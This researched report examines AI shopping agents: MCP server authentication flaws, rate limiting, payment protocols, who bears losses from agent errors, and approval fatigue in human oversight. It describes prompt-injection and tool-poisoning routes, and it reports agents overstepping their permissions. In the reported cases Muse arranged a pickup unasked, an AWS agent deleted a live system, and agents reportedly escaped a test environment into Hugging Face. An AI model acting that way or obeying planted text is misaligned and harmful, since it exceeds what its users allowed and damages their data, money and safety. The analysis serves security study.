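In the largest test of live MCP servers, 40.55% of the 7,973 servers let anyone use their functions without logging in. Another 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed key or password. The test, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find candidates, then contacted each one to confirm that it was an MCP server.

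The 40% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and it gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common, on 114 servers, concerned registration. These servers let a newly registered app choose any return address for the one-time code. An attack could go like this:

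1. The attacker registers a fake app with a return address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine sign-in page.
3. The victim signs in and consents.
4. The service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token to the victim's account.

Proof that an app started the request doesn't help here, because the attacker started it. A consent page that showed the return address might warn the victim, but an attacker could make 72 of the servers skip or hide that information.

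These 119 servers aren't typical, because the researchers could test only services that let strangers register automatically. They set aside 316 others because of strict company access controls, and those are presumably among the better-protected ones. Flaws are also common in OAuth generally. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The tests are good evidence that open registration is dangerous, but they reveal little about how well a bank would guard its own server.

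*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a paper from the security industry, reports a higher figure, with 91.8% of 414 servers lacking OAuth. Padilla lists an affiliation with CobaltoSec and may benefit from alarming results. Many of the servers without OAuth still required a key or password. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that required no credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) required none. Almost 42% of the servers in that scan had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments rather than servers run by businesses such as supermarkets.

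Some of the open servers were still dangerous to their owners. Padilla counted 687 functions that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to let anyone run commands on the host machine.

Studies of server code report much lower rates. Hasan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), they found that 7.2% had general security flaws and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, in which a function's description contains hidden instructions for the agent. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports vulnerability rates between 1.2% and 4.4% among servers on four public registries. These rates are compatible with the live scans, because code alone seldom shows whether the owner put a login in front of the finished server. Each study looked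 for different things, so comparing them can't establish that security got worse between 2025 and 2026.

Whether a server has a login seems to depend heavily on the software's defaults. According to Padilla, a new internet server set up the usual way has no login unless the developer adds one. The hosting company Smithery puts a sign-in service in front of every server it hosts. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers there, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. Although that 35% is only seven servers, the explanation is simple and plausible.

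This partly supports the race argument. Anderson predicted that platforms would keep security optional because it makes developers' work harder, and MCP's maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. But the Smithery result suggests that a few hosting companies could protect thousands of small firms with little effort by changing a default.

All these scans predate most of the servers now in the registry, and none measured how well large retailers or banks protect customers' accounts. They are best read as evidence about small developers working in a hurry.

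### Why a limit on each customer isn't enough

MCP leaves each service to set its own rate limits, and a common way to enforce one is the token bucket. Its tokens are counters, unrelated to access tokens. A bucket might hold 60 tokens and gain one every second until it is full. Each request removes a token, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses further requests or makes them wait. An agent that has been idle can therefore send 60 requests at once and then one a second.

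If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r a second, the most requests it can let through in t seconds is

**B + r × t**

With B = 60 and r = 1, that comes to 120 requests in the first minute and 60 a minute after that. Allowing a short burst is useful because an agent comparing detergents needs many pages quickly and then none for a week.

If a shop gives each customer such a bucket, the limit stops one runaway agent from placing orders all night, but it does little to protect the shop from the combined traffic of all the agents. If 100,000 customers' agents each make 60 requests a minute, the shop receives 6 million requests a minute, or 100,000 a second, without any customer exceeding the limit. If all the agents start with full buckets at the same moment, 6 million requests can arrive almost at once.

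Human shoppers rarely all act at the same moment, but agents might. An agent provider could schedule everyone's weekly shop for 8 a.m., or a popular agent could watch for the same discount for all its users.

The shop could lower every customer's limit. But if its computers can handle 5,000 agent requests a second and 100,000 agents share that capacity equally, each agent gets three requests a minute and would need more than 13 minutes to look at forty detergents. The limit would also slow agents down needlessly most of the time, when few are active.

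### Limits by provider, cost and value

A better arrangement also sets a rate limit for each agent provider. The shop might allow Meta's agents 2,000 requests a second across all customers, keep a small limit for each customer, and require every request to pass both. If Meta's agents reach their limit, Meta can spread their visits over the morning or fix the fault that causes the traffic, which no individual customer could do.

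If a shop limits the rate of requests from each agent provider, a few very active users could use up a provider's allowance and leave everyone else's agents waiting, unless the provider shares it out fairly. The shop also has to decide how large an allowance to give a new provider with a few hundred users.

The shop must also know which provider is making each request. Under dynamic registration, each copy of an app usually gets its own identifier, so one agent provider can look like thousands of unrelated programs. The web-address method gives an app the same identifier everywhere, which makes it practical to set one limit for the whole provider. Since July 2026, apps should also state their name with every request, but a program can state any name.

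Some requests cause more work than others, so a shop can deduct more tokens for those, say one for a price check, ten for a search and fifty for a year of order history. An agent whose bucket gains 60 tokens a minute could then make 60 price checks or six searches a minute. Shopify already meters some of its developers' queries by their calculated load.

MCP made rate limiting easier in July 2026. An app must now put the name of the function it wants in the message header, where a rate limiter can read it without opening the rest of the message. The name alone doesn't show whether a search will return ten products or ten thousand, so the new rules also let a server choose other details for the app to copy into the header.

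Neither kind of limit matches the harm an agent can do to its customer. A thousand price checks cost the customer nothing, while one request can buy a $3,000 television. For purchases, the bucket can hold dollars. If it holds up to $100 and gains $50 a week, an agent can spend at most $300 in four weeks, however it divides the orders. Changes that are hard to undo, such as a new delivery address, could have their own bucket that allows one a month.

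A shop can limit only what an agent spends there. An agent with a $100 limit at each of ten shops could spend $1,000 in an afternoon without any one shop seeing an unusual order. A card issuer or digital wallet can cap the total because all the payments pass through it.

### Checkout, payment and identity standards

Newer standards fill some of the gaps in the OAuth procedure. The Agentic Commerce Protocol deals with the missing purpose, at least for payments, by using a payment token that states the shop, the maximum amount and its expiry time. A planted review might still change what goes into the cart, but the agent can't use that token to pay a different shop or spend more than the maximum.

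Google announced a rival protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. It covers more of the purchase. A shop publishes a file that lists what it supports, such as checkout, account linking and order tracking. The agent compares the list with its own abilities, and the two use the features both support. A shop can therefore offer checkout to agents without letting them into customers' accounts. A shop that does link accounts uses OAuth, so its scopes can still be too broad.

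The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates to record what the customer agreed to. Mandates are digitally signed statements, so any alteration is detectable. If the customer is present, they approve a mandate with the exact items and price. If they will be away, they sign one in advance, such as "milk, sourdough and detergent tomorrow, under $60", and the agent later presents it with a matching cart. The protocol can also use a separate mandate to notify the card issuer that an agent was involved.

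An instruction the customer signs in advance gives the shop and the bank much more information than a scope such as "place orders". It works best when it is precise. If the customer signs "the usual groceries, at a sensible price", the agent still has to guess what they meant, even though the signature proves they gave the instruction.

Signed requests help a website recognise an agent's provider. The provider publishes a public key on its own site and signs each request with the matching secret key. The website checks the signature, so an impostor can't pass as Muse just by using the name. The website can then set provider-wide rate limits even for browser agents, which may never go through MCP. The signature doesn't show which customer sent the agent or whether they agreed to the purchase. A provider that expects a shop to block its agents also has little reason to sign.

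Zhou and colleagues describe a proposal by South and colleagues for authenticated delegation, which extends OAuth with credentials for the agent itself so that a service can check who delegated what to which agent. If that agent passes work to another, the second should get no more authority than the first had. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, still considers this delegation between agents an unsolved problem.

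Companies are closer to having a working authorization system for their own employees' agents. An MCP extension lets an employer's existing sign-in system control which services those agents can reach. The extension became stable in June 2026, and Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta have adopted it. Running such a system takes an IT department, which households don't have.

| Standard | Signs of use |
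|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | About a dozen Shopify merchants went live with ChatGPT's checkout before it closed; seven large retailers then used the protocol to supply product data |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google developed it with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target |
| Agent Payments Protocol | More than 60 organisations backed it at launch |
| Signed agent requests | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its visits; Visa has built a shopping standard on the same method |
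| Authenticated delegation | A research proposal, with parts now on MCP's roadmap |

Most of these are lists of supporters, and supporting a standard commits a company to little. Only the Agentic Commerce Protocol has an actual count of shops, and that count was tiny. Tools for granting precise permissions exist, but few purchases seem to depend on them yet.

They also protect only the purchases that go through them. When a browser agent pays with the customer's saved card, the shop receives no mandate, no limited payment token and no scope.

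## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to buy "a good coffee machine, not too expensive", and is then charged $600 for an espresso machine. The agent may have misread the request. It may have followed text on the seller's page that instructed AI agents to choose the most expensive model. Or a thief may have stolen the agent's access token and had the machine sent to another address.

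The charge can look the same in all three cases, even though the cause largely determines who pays. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

| Cause | Who probably pays in the United States | Who probably pays in the EU | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return | The customer, but most goods can go back within 14 days | Does an order the customer never expected bind them? |
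| Misleading text | The customer, unless they can recover the money from a dishonest seller | The same, with the 14-day right of return | Does deceiving an agent count as deceiving its user? |
| Stolen token | Usually the shop, after the bank refunds the customer | The bank, or the shop if it didn't support strong authentication | Does a customer who shared a password lose protection? |

### The agent misreads the instruction

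American contract law would probably hold the customer to the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The drafters, who had simple programs in mind, described them in the official comments as tools whose users are responsible for the results. But they also foresaw software that could act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the law to it.

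UETA lets people cancel some mistaken transactions, but the exception fits this case badly. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout can cancel if the site gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return the goods and haven't benefited from them. Here the customer's own agent, not the customer, chose the machine, and it probably clicked through a confirmation page. Under the older law of mistake, a buyer may also get out of the contract if the seller had reason to know of the error. An order for 600 espresso machines might make a shop suspicious, but an order for one at full price wouldn't.

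A customer who paid by debit card could ask the bank for a refund under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that the rule protects customers against unauthorized transfers, but generally not against transfers by someone they gave their card, code or other means of access.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers a situation very similar to an agent's mistake. If you give a relative or co-worker your card and they exceed the authority you gave them, you are fully liable until you tell the bank they no longer have permission.

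Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't fit the commentary exactly. A court might decide that the customer gave the card to the agent provider. It might instead treat the agent as the customer's tool, as the appeal judges did under hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Either way, the customer would bear the $600.

Credit cards give customers more grounds for a dispute, though none fits this order well. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with "apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorized. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot buy fuel with its card, then disputed about $89,000 he had charged for flights it hadn't approved. The court held the company liable because giving him the card had made him appear authorized to the fuel sellers.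 Cardholders can also dispute goods that a shop didn't deliver as agreed, but this shop delivered what the agent ordered.

In practice, the customer's best option is to return the machine. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return goods, although large retailers usually allow it. In the EU, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, and the customer usually pays the return postage.

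Europeans' right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover fresh food, made-to-order goods or hotel rooms for particular dates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine uses the instruction to "book a good hotel in New York" to show how an agent could spend much more than its user expected. A European who gave that instruction might have no better protection than an American.

Whether the customer placed a binding order is also less certain in Europe. National contract law decides whether an agent's acts bind its user. EU law also requires an online shop to get the consumer's explicit acknowledgement that the order commits them to pay, usually through a clearly worded button. Without that acknowledgement, the consumer isn't bound. It is unsettled whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement.

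European payment law also allows refunds of some card payments that customers did authorize. Customers have eight weeks to claim if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, as can happen with car hire. Someone who told an agent "not too expensive" could claim on these grounds, but the bank could reply that the agent had approved exactly $600.

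### Text on the page misleads the agent

If the seller planted the text, the customer has a claim against the seller. A buyer can usually cancel a contract made because of a seller's false statement, and American and European consumer laws prohibit deceptive selling. But a hidden line telling AI agents to choose the $600 machine may contain no false statement about the machine. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to be hard to distinguish persuading an agent from interfering with it. European law is similarly hard to apply, because the test is generally whether a practice would mislead an average consumer, and a person might never see the text.

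If a stranger planted the text in a review, the seller may have done nothing dishonest. The customer could argue that any shop inviting agents should remove such instructions, but no established rule requires it to. An honest shop would probably take the machine back. A gift card would be harder to recover, because the stranger may have spent it before the customer notices.

The customer's bank is unlikely to be liable for a debit payment. Regulation E protects customers when a criminal obtains their card or login through fraud. Here the seller or reviewer obtained neither, and only persuaded an agent that already had access. A customer could argue that they never authorized the agent to follow strangers' instructions, but the regulation's commentary makes customers liable even when their helper exceeds its authority.

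*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives some support for holding a company to what its software tells customers. Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

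If a shop's chatbot quoted the wrong price to a customer's agent, the reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada would favour the customer. But that was a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself. A customer whose agent read the answer would have to show that software can rely on a statement on their behalf. A shop can also use the reasoning against customers by arguing that if Air Canada is responsible for its chatbot, customers are responsible for their agents.

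### A thief uses the access token

Customers have much better protection against theft. Under Regulation E, a customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and a customer who doesn't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of the bank statement can lose more. The legal maximum on a credit card is $50, which card networks usually waive.

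The thief may have got the token by breaking into the agent provider's systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* cover a close equivalent, in which a customer shares account details with a merchant or lender and a hacker steals them from that company. A transfer the hacker makes with those details is still unauthorized. Carelessness doesn't raise the customer's liability, even if they wrote their PIN on the card.

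The bank refunds the customer but often doesn't bear the loss. Under card network rules, it can normally reverse an online payment that the cardholder didn't make, a process called a chargeback. The shop then loses the $600 and the espresso machine, and usually pays a fee. If the cardholder's bank verified the buyer through the networks' online authentication system, the bank usually bears the loss instead. A shop could try to recover the money from an agent provider that let the token leak, but its success would depend largely on their contract.

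In the EU, a customer normally loses at most €50, and nothing if the bank didn't require strong authentication. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose more. A bank might call it grossly negligent to give an unlicensed agent a password, especially if the agent could also read text messages from the bank. A customer who approved a limited token on the bank's own page would have a stronger case.

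Better records could help identify the cause of a mistake. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that let an agent pay with its own card token. Visa's programme can also receive the customer's instructions, which would help show whether the agent ignored a price limit or the customer never set one. Even with this evidence, the networks would still need a rule for who pays when the agent is at fault.

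### Why product liability rarely helps

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation from its maker without proving the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove. Weak security can be a defect, and the maker can't reduce its liability just because a hacker exploited it.

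The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The maker might have to pay if an agent ordered food containing nuts for someone with an allergy and they became ill, or if a faulty agent deleted a family's photographs. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as $600 spent on the wrong coffee machine. American product liability law has a similar limit in most states.

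A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's careless use of AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Most wrong purchases in Europe therefore still fall under contract, consumer and payment law, even when the agent's design was clearly at fault.

### Contracts that put the loss on customers

Several large American banks rewrote their terms in November 2026 to make customers liable when an AI assistant sends money wrongly, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, lets the bank treat a request from a customer's AI tool as if it came directly from the customer.

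In other parts of the agreement, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank disclaims any duty to check what agents do, even when someone has manipulated the information an agent receives. Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission themselves and keep proof that they did. That could be difficult, since MCP has no standard procedure for revoking access.

This partly extends an old rule to AI agents. In May, before Wells Fargo added the section on AI, its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for everything a human delegate did, including transactions they "did not want or intend". But an accountant or adult child is easier to supervise than an AI agent, and less likely to follow instructions hidden on a web page.

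Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

For a personal account, that clause may not be enforceable. Federal law doesn't let a contract take away rights under Regulation E, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance treats a payment by a hacker as unauthorized. Wells Fargo makes its own clause subject to applicable law. A bank could argue that the customer gave the agent real authority to pay, which is a good argument if the agent misread an instruction but a poor one if a thief made the payment. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, so a small company whose agent paid the wrong supplier could lose the whole payment.

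Retailers have begun to use similar wording. Parisi (2026) reported in *Fashion Briefing* in April that, under Target's terms, purchases made through Google's Gemini are "considered transactions authorized by you." This would make it harder for a customer to dispute a purchase with a bank as unauthorized, but it doesn't by itself stop the customer from returning the item under Target's ordinary policy.

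Walmart's approvals and spending limits could stop an agent from buying a $600 machine on its own. But a customer who taps "confirm" without reading gives Walmart good evidence that they agreed to the purchase.

Agent providers also limit what they owe. OpenAI's American consumer terms of December 2024 capped its total liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $600, and someone using a free agent at most $100, assuming they could prove a claim. Courts in Europe can strike out unfair consumer terms, so such a cap may be weaker there.

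A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. Only providers can make an agent ask "how expensive is too expensive?" before it buys. But they could fairly reply that software can't follow a limit the customer never set.

The proposed AI AGENT Act would require agents to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers that broke these duties could face large penalties from the FTC. The bill does not settle when an agent's act binds its user or who bears the loss.

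### Insurance

Few people would insure a single $600 coffee machine, but a fault that repeated the same mistaken order 10,000 times would cost $6 million. A shop or agent provider that had to refund those orders might claim on its insurance.

Some American insurers have been trying to avoid such claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they might not have paid for wrong orders anyway. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability policies, which are more likely to cover a customer's financial loss.

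Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for losses caused by poorly performing AI systems, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies mostly protect businesses. A household is more likely to have identity theft cover, which might help if someone steals an agent's access token but not if the agent makes a mistake because its instructions were vague.

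Insurance can make a firm more or less careful with AI agents. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm has little reason to spend money on safeguards. An insurer can encourage safeguards by charging less when a firm limits its agents' permissions and uses access tokens that expire quickly. If the policy excludes losses caused by agents, the firm bears whatever losses the law assigns to it.

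### How much of the loss the shop bears

In the race argument, the hypothetical shop opened to agents early as long as it bore less than 40% of a failure's cost. The three causes suggest that this share depends heavily on the kind of failure.

Suppose the shop's $200 million failure consists of $100 million in losses from misread instructions, $60 million from purchases prompted by planted text and $40 million from thefts. If the shop bears only the thefts, through chargebacks, its share of the loss, b, is 20% and it opens early. If European-style returns also made it absorb a quarter of the cost of misread instructions, b would rise to 32.5%, still too low to make it wait. If a rule made the shop pay for both thefts and planted text, b would be 50%, and the shop would wait until it had better safeguards.

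If agent providers had to pay for misread instructions, the shop's share would stay at 20%. Losses could still fall, because providers would have more reason to make agents ask questions and avoid shops with untrustworthy pages. Terms that make customers pay give neither the provider nor the shop much reason to improve, unless customers stop using agents as a result.

Banks already bear a large share of the losses from stolen logins, and many have kept outside agents out. Albu reports that Bank of America will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorize. The inequality predicts this caution, although banks also have a motive to keep agents out because they want to hold on to deposits that earn little interest. If courts uphold the new terms, banks will bear a smaller share of the losses and have less reason to wait for better safeguards before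 letting agents in.

### What happened when card liability moved

American shops have faced a deliberate change in liability before. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a thief used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chip technology. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the magnetic stripe, the shop paid.

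Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by the end of 2018. At merchants that had upgraded their terminals, counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters. Some would have upgraded anyway, since the networks had announced the change in 2011 and a huge theft of card data from Target in 2013 had alarmed the industry. Still, a nearly eightfold increase in just over three years suggests that liability affected how much merchants were willing to spend. It also supports Anderson's point, based on cash machines, that firms guard most carefully against losses they bear themselves.

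A costly upgrade can delay such a rule. The networks postponed the deadline for petrol stations from 2017 to 2021 because replacing the card readers in pumps was expensive.

Fraud also shifted to remote payments, such as online purchases, where chips gave no protection. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote payment fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing too, so this shift probably explains only part of the rise.

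Card networks could adopt a similar rule for agents. A shop that accepted an agent's order without a signed record of the customer's instructions would pay if the order was wrong, and an agent provider would pay if its agent ignored the record. Shops and providers would then have a financial reason to adopt the standards that few purchases use today. But the rule would have to cover browser agents too, or the losses might move to purchases made through them, as card fraud moved online.

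## What broad access does to security and human oversight

The customer with the $600 coffee machine suffered one loss at one shop. An agent with broad access may also be able to use that customer's email, calendar, files and bank account. If it goes wrong, the damage can spread from one service to the next. A fault in its model can also affect thousands of other customers on the same day.

### How small failures become large ones

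Suppose a customer links an agent to ten services, and strangers can leave text in each of them, such as an email, a review or a comment on a shared file. If the agent can also act in all ten, instructions planted in one service could trigger an action in any of the other nine, for a total of 90 possible routes. With two services, there would be only two routes. Letting the agent act in three of the ten services and only read the rest would cut the 90 routes to 27. A supermarket can remove planted instructions from its own pages, but not from the customer's inbox.

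A thief who steals the agent's access tokens can get into every linked service without having to deceive the agent. An agent provider that stores tokens for all its customers is a much larger target.

Errors also cluster when many people use the same model. If 100,000 people buy a phone charger from the same page, and each has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one, the shop will get about 1,000 wrong orders. If they all send agents that run on one model, and the page has a 1% chance of confusing that model, there is a 99% chance of no wrong orders and a 1% chance of 100,000. The average is still 1,000, but few shops could handle 100,000 returns at once. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because customers word their requests differently.

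The newest models are hard to deceive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios containing text planted to deceive the model, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with an automatic safety check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and the planted texts had targeted an older Claude model, so a real attacker could tailor texts better to the newer ones. Even if the average success rate is low, a text that deceives a model once will probably deceive it in many customers' sessions.

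### Thefts and leaks through connected agents

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use for sales and marketing. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and some had also connected it to their email. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders broke into the systems of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole its customers' tokens.

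Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves used Drift's tokens to copy large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 to 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the copying began and about five months after the intruders first got in.

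Cancelling the tokens didn't end the danger, because the thieves had searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other services. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of accounts. They could reach only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, so the limits on each permission held. No one has reported a mistake by Drift itself, and any popular app with as many tokens would have carried the same risk.

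Asana, which sells project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. A flaw, apparently present from the start, could show one company's data to another company's users. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana found the flaw on 4 June and told customers on 16 June. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), about 1,000 customers may have had task details, comments or uploaded files exposed, though Asana had no sign that anyone had looked at them. Lyons reported for The Register that the server was offline from 5 to 17 June, and that customers then had to reconnect by hand.

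Asana's competitor Atlassian opened its own MCP server in the same month, and both companies launched before MCP's authorization rules had settled. This timing fits the race argument, but neither company has said that the other's plans hurried it. Asana's flaw was also in its own code, so better MCP rules might not have prevented it. In a later note to customers, Atlassian warns that "new risks are emerging" and calls connecting an agent "a customer-elected action".

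The best-documented case of 2026 began when an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, signed up for Context.ai's office suite with a work account and chose "Allow All", according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). The suite's AI agents could act in people's other apps. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google accounts.

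An intruder broke into Context.ai in March and used a stolen token to take over a Vercel employee's Google account. The intruder then reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and API keys. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more, but gave no total (Vercel, 2026). Context.ai noticed the break-in in March but realised only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens too. Trend Micro reports that one Vercel customer said OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, but it found no other source for the claim.

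Context.ai shut down the office suite. Vercel introduced safer defaults for storing secrets and made its activity log easier to use. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

### Agents that did too much

Some cases from 2026 involved no thief. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots from a man who had asked Muse to handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether the seller had earlier given Muse permission.

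Muse can also inconvenience other shoppers. In a test by The Verge, it repeatedly renewed 20-minute reservations on the resale site The RealReal, holding ten luxury items for hours without buying any, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*. Many of the site's items are one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them in the meantime. A cap on reservations per customer would solve this, but there was little need for one with human shoppers because few people would have the patience to keep renewing reservations for hours.

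Companies have had similar trouble with their own agents. Axios reports that an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed it, giving staff access to sensitive company and customer information, though Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at the information. At Amazon Web Services, someone gave an agent the wrong permissions, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. These cases are evidence about broad permissions but not about competition, since neither company was opening a service to win customers.

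Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not given them access, so the break-in is not evidence of what firms do under market pressure.

### How often people approve without checking

People approve nearly all of an agent's requests for permission, so asking them before each important action may catch fewer of these mistakes than it should. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, accept 97% of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless, but Anthropic also tested what happens when a request is harmful.

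In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

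The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits from showing that its agents can work with fewer interruptions. Still, neither fact easily explains the drop during a session, because both were already true at the start.

Many people avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the person had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had not made the consequences clear, with some reports involving both.

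Shoppers may behave differently from programmers. The closest evidence is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then decided the cases marked "ask".

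| Action the user had not requested | Approved when the agent asked about everything | Approved when the user's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
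| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The last column leaves out people who chose "never", so it makes the second group look more permissive than it was. Counting everyone, about 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead in that group, compared with 40% in the first. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had decided very little in advance. Some may have approved the insurance because they wanted it, and no real money or messages were at stake. But Walmart's default of asking customers to confirm each purchase depends on the same kind of decision.

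Asking a person to approve more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times, and notes that a tired person may approve the one dangerous action among the hundreds. Anthropic's figures show how large the effect could be. If a person late in a long session refuses 5% of dangerous actions, asking about every action stops 5% of them. A check that flagged only a third of the dangerous actions for a fresh person, who refused 17% of those, would stop nearly 6% of the total.

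In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The change reduces interruptions and probably accidents, but leaves more decisions to software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for often making people choose between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over.

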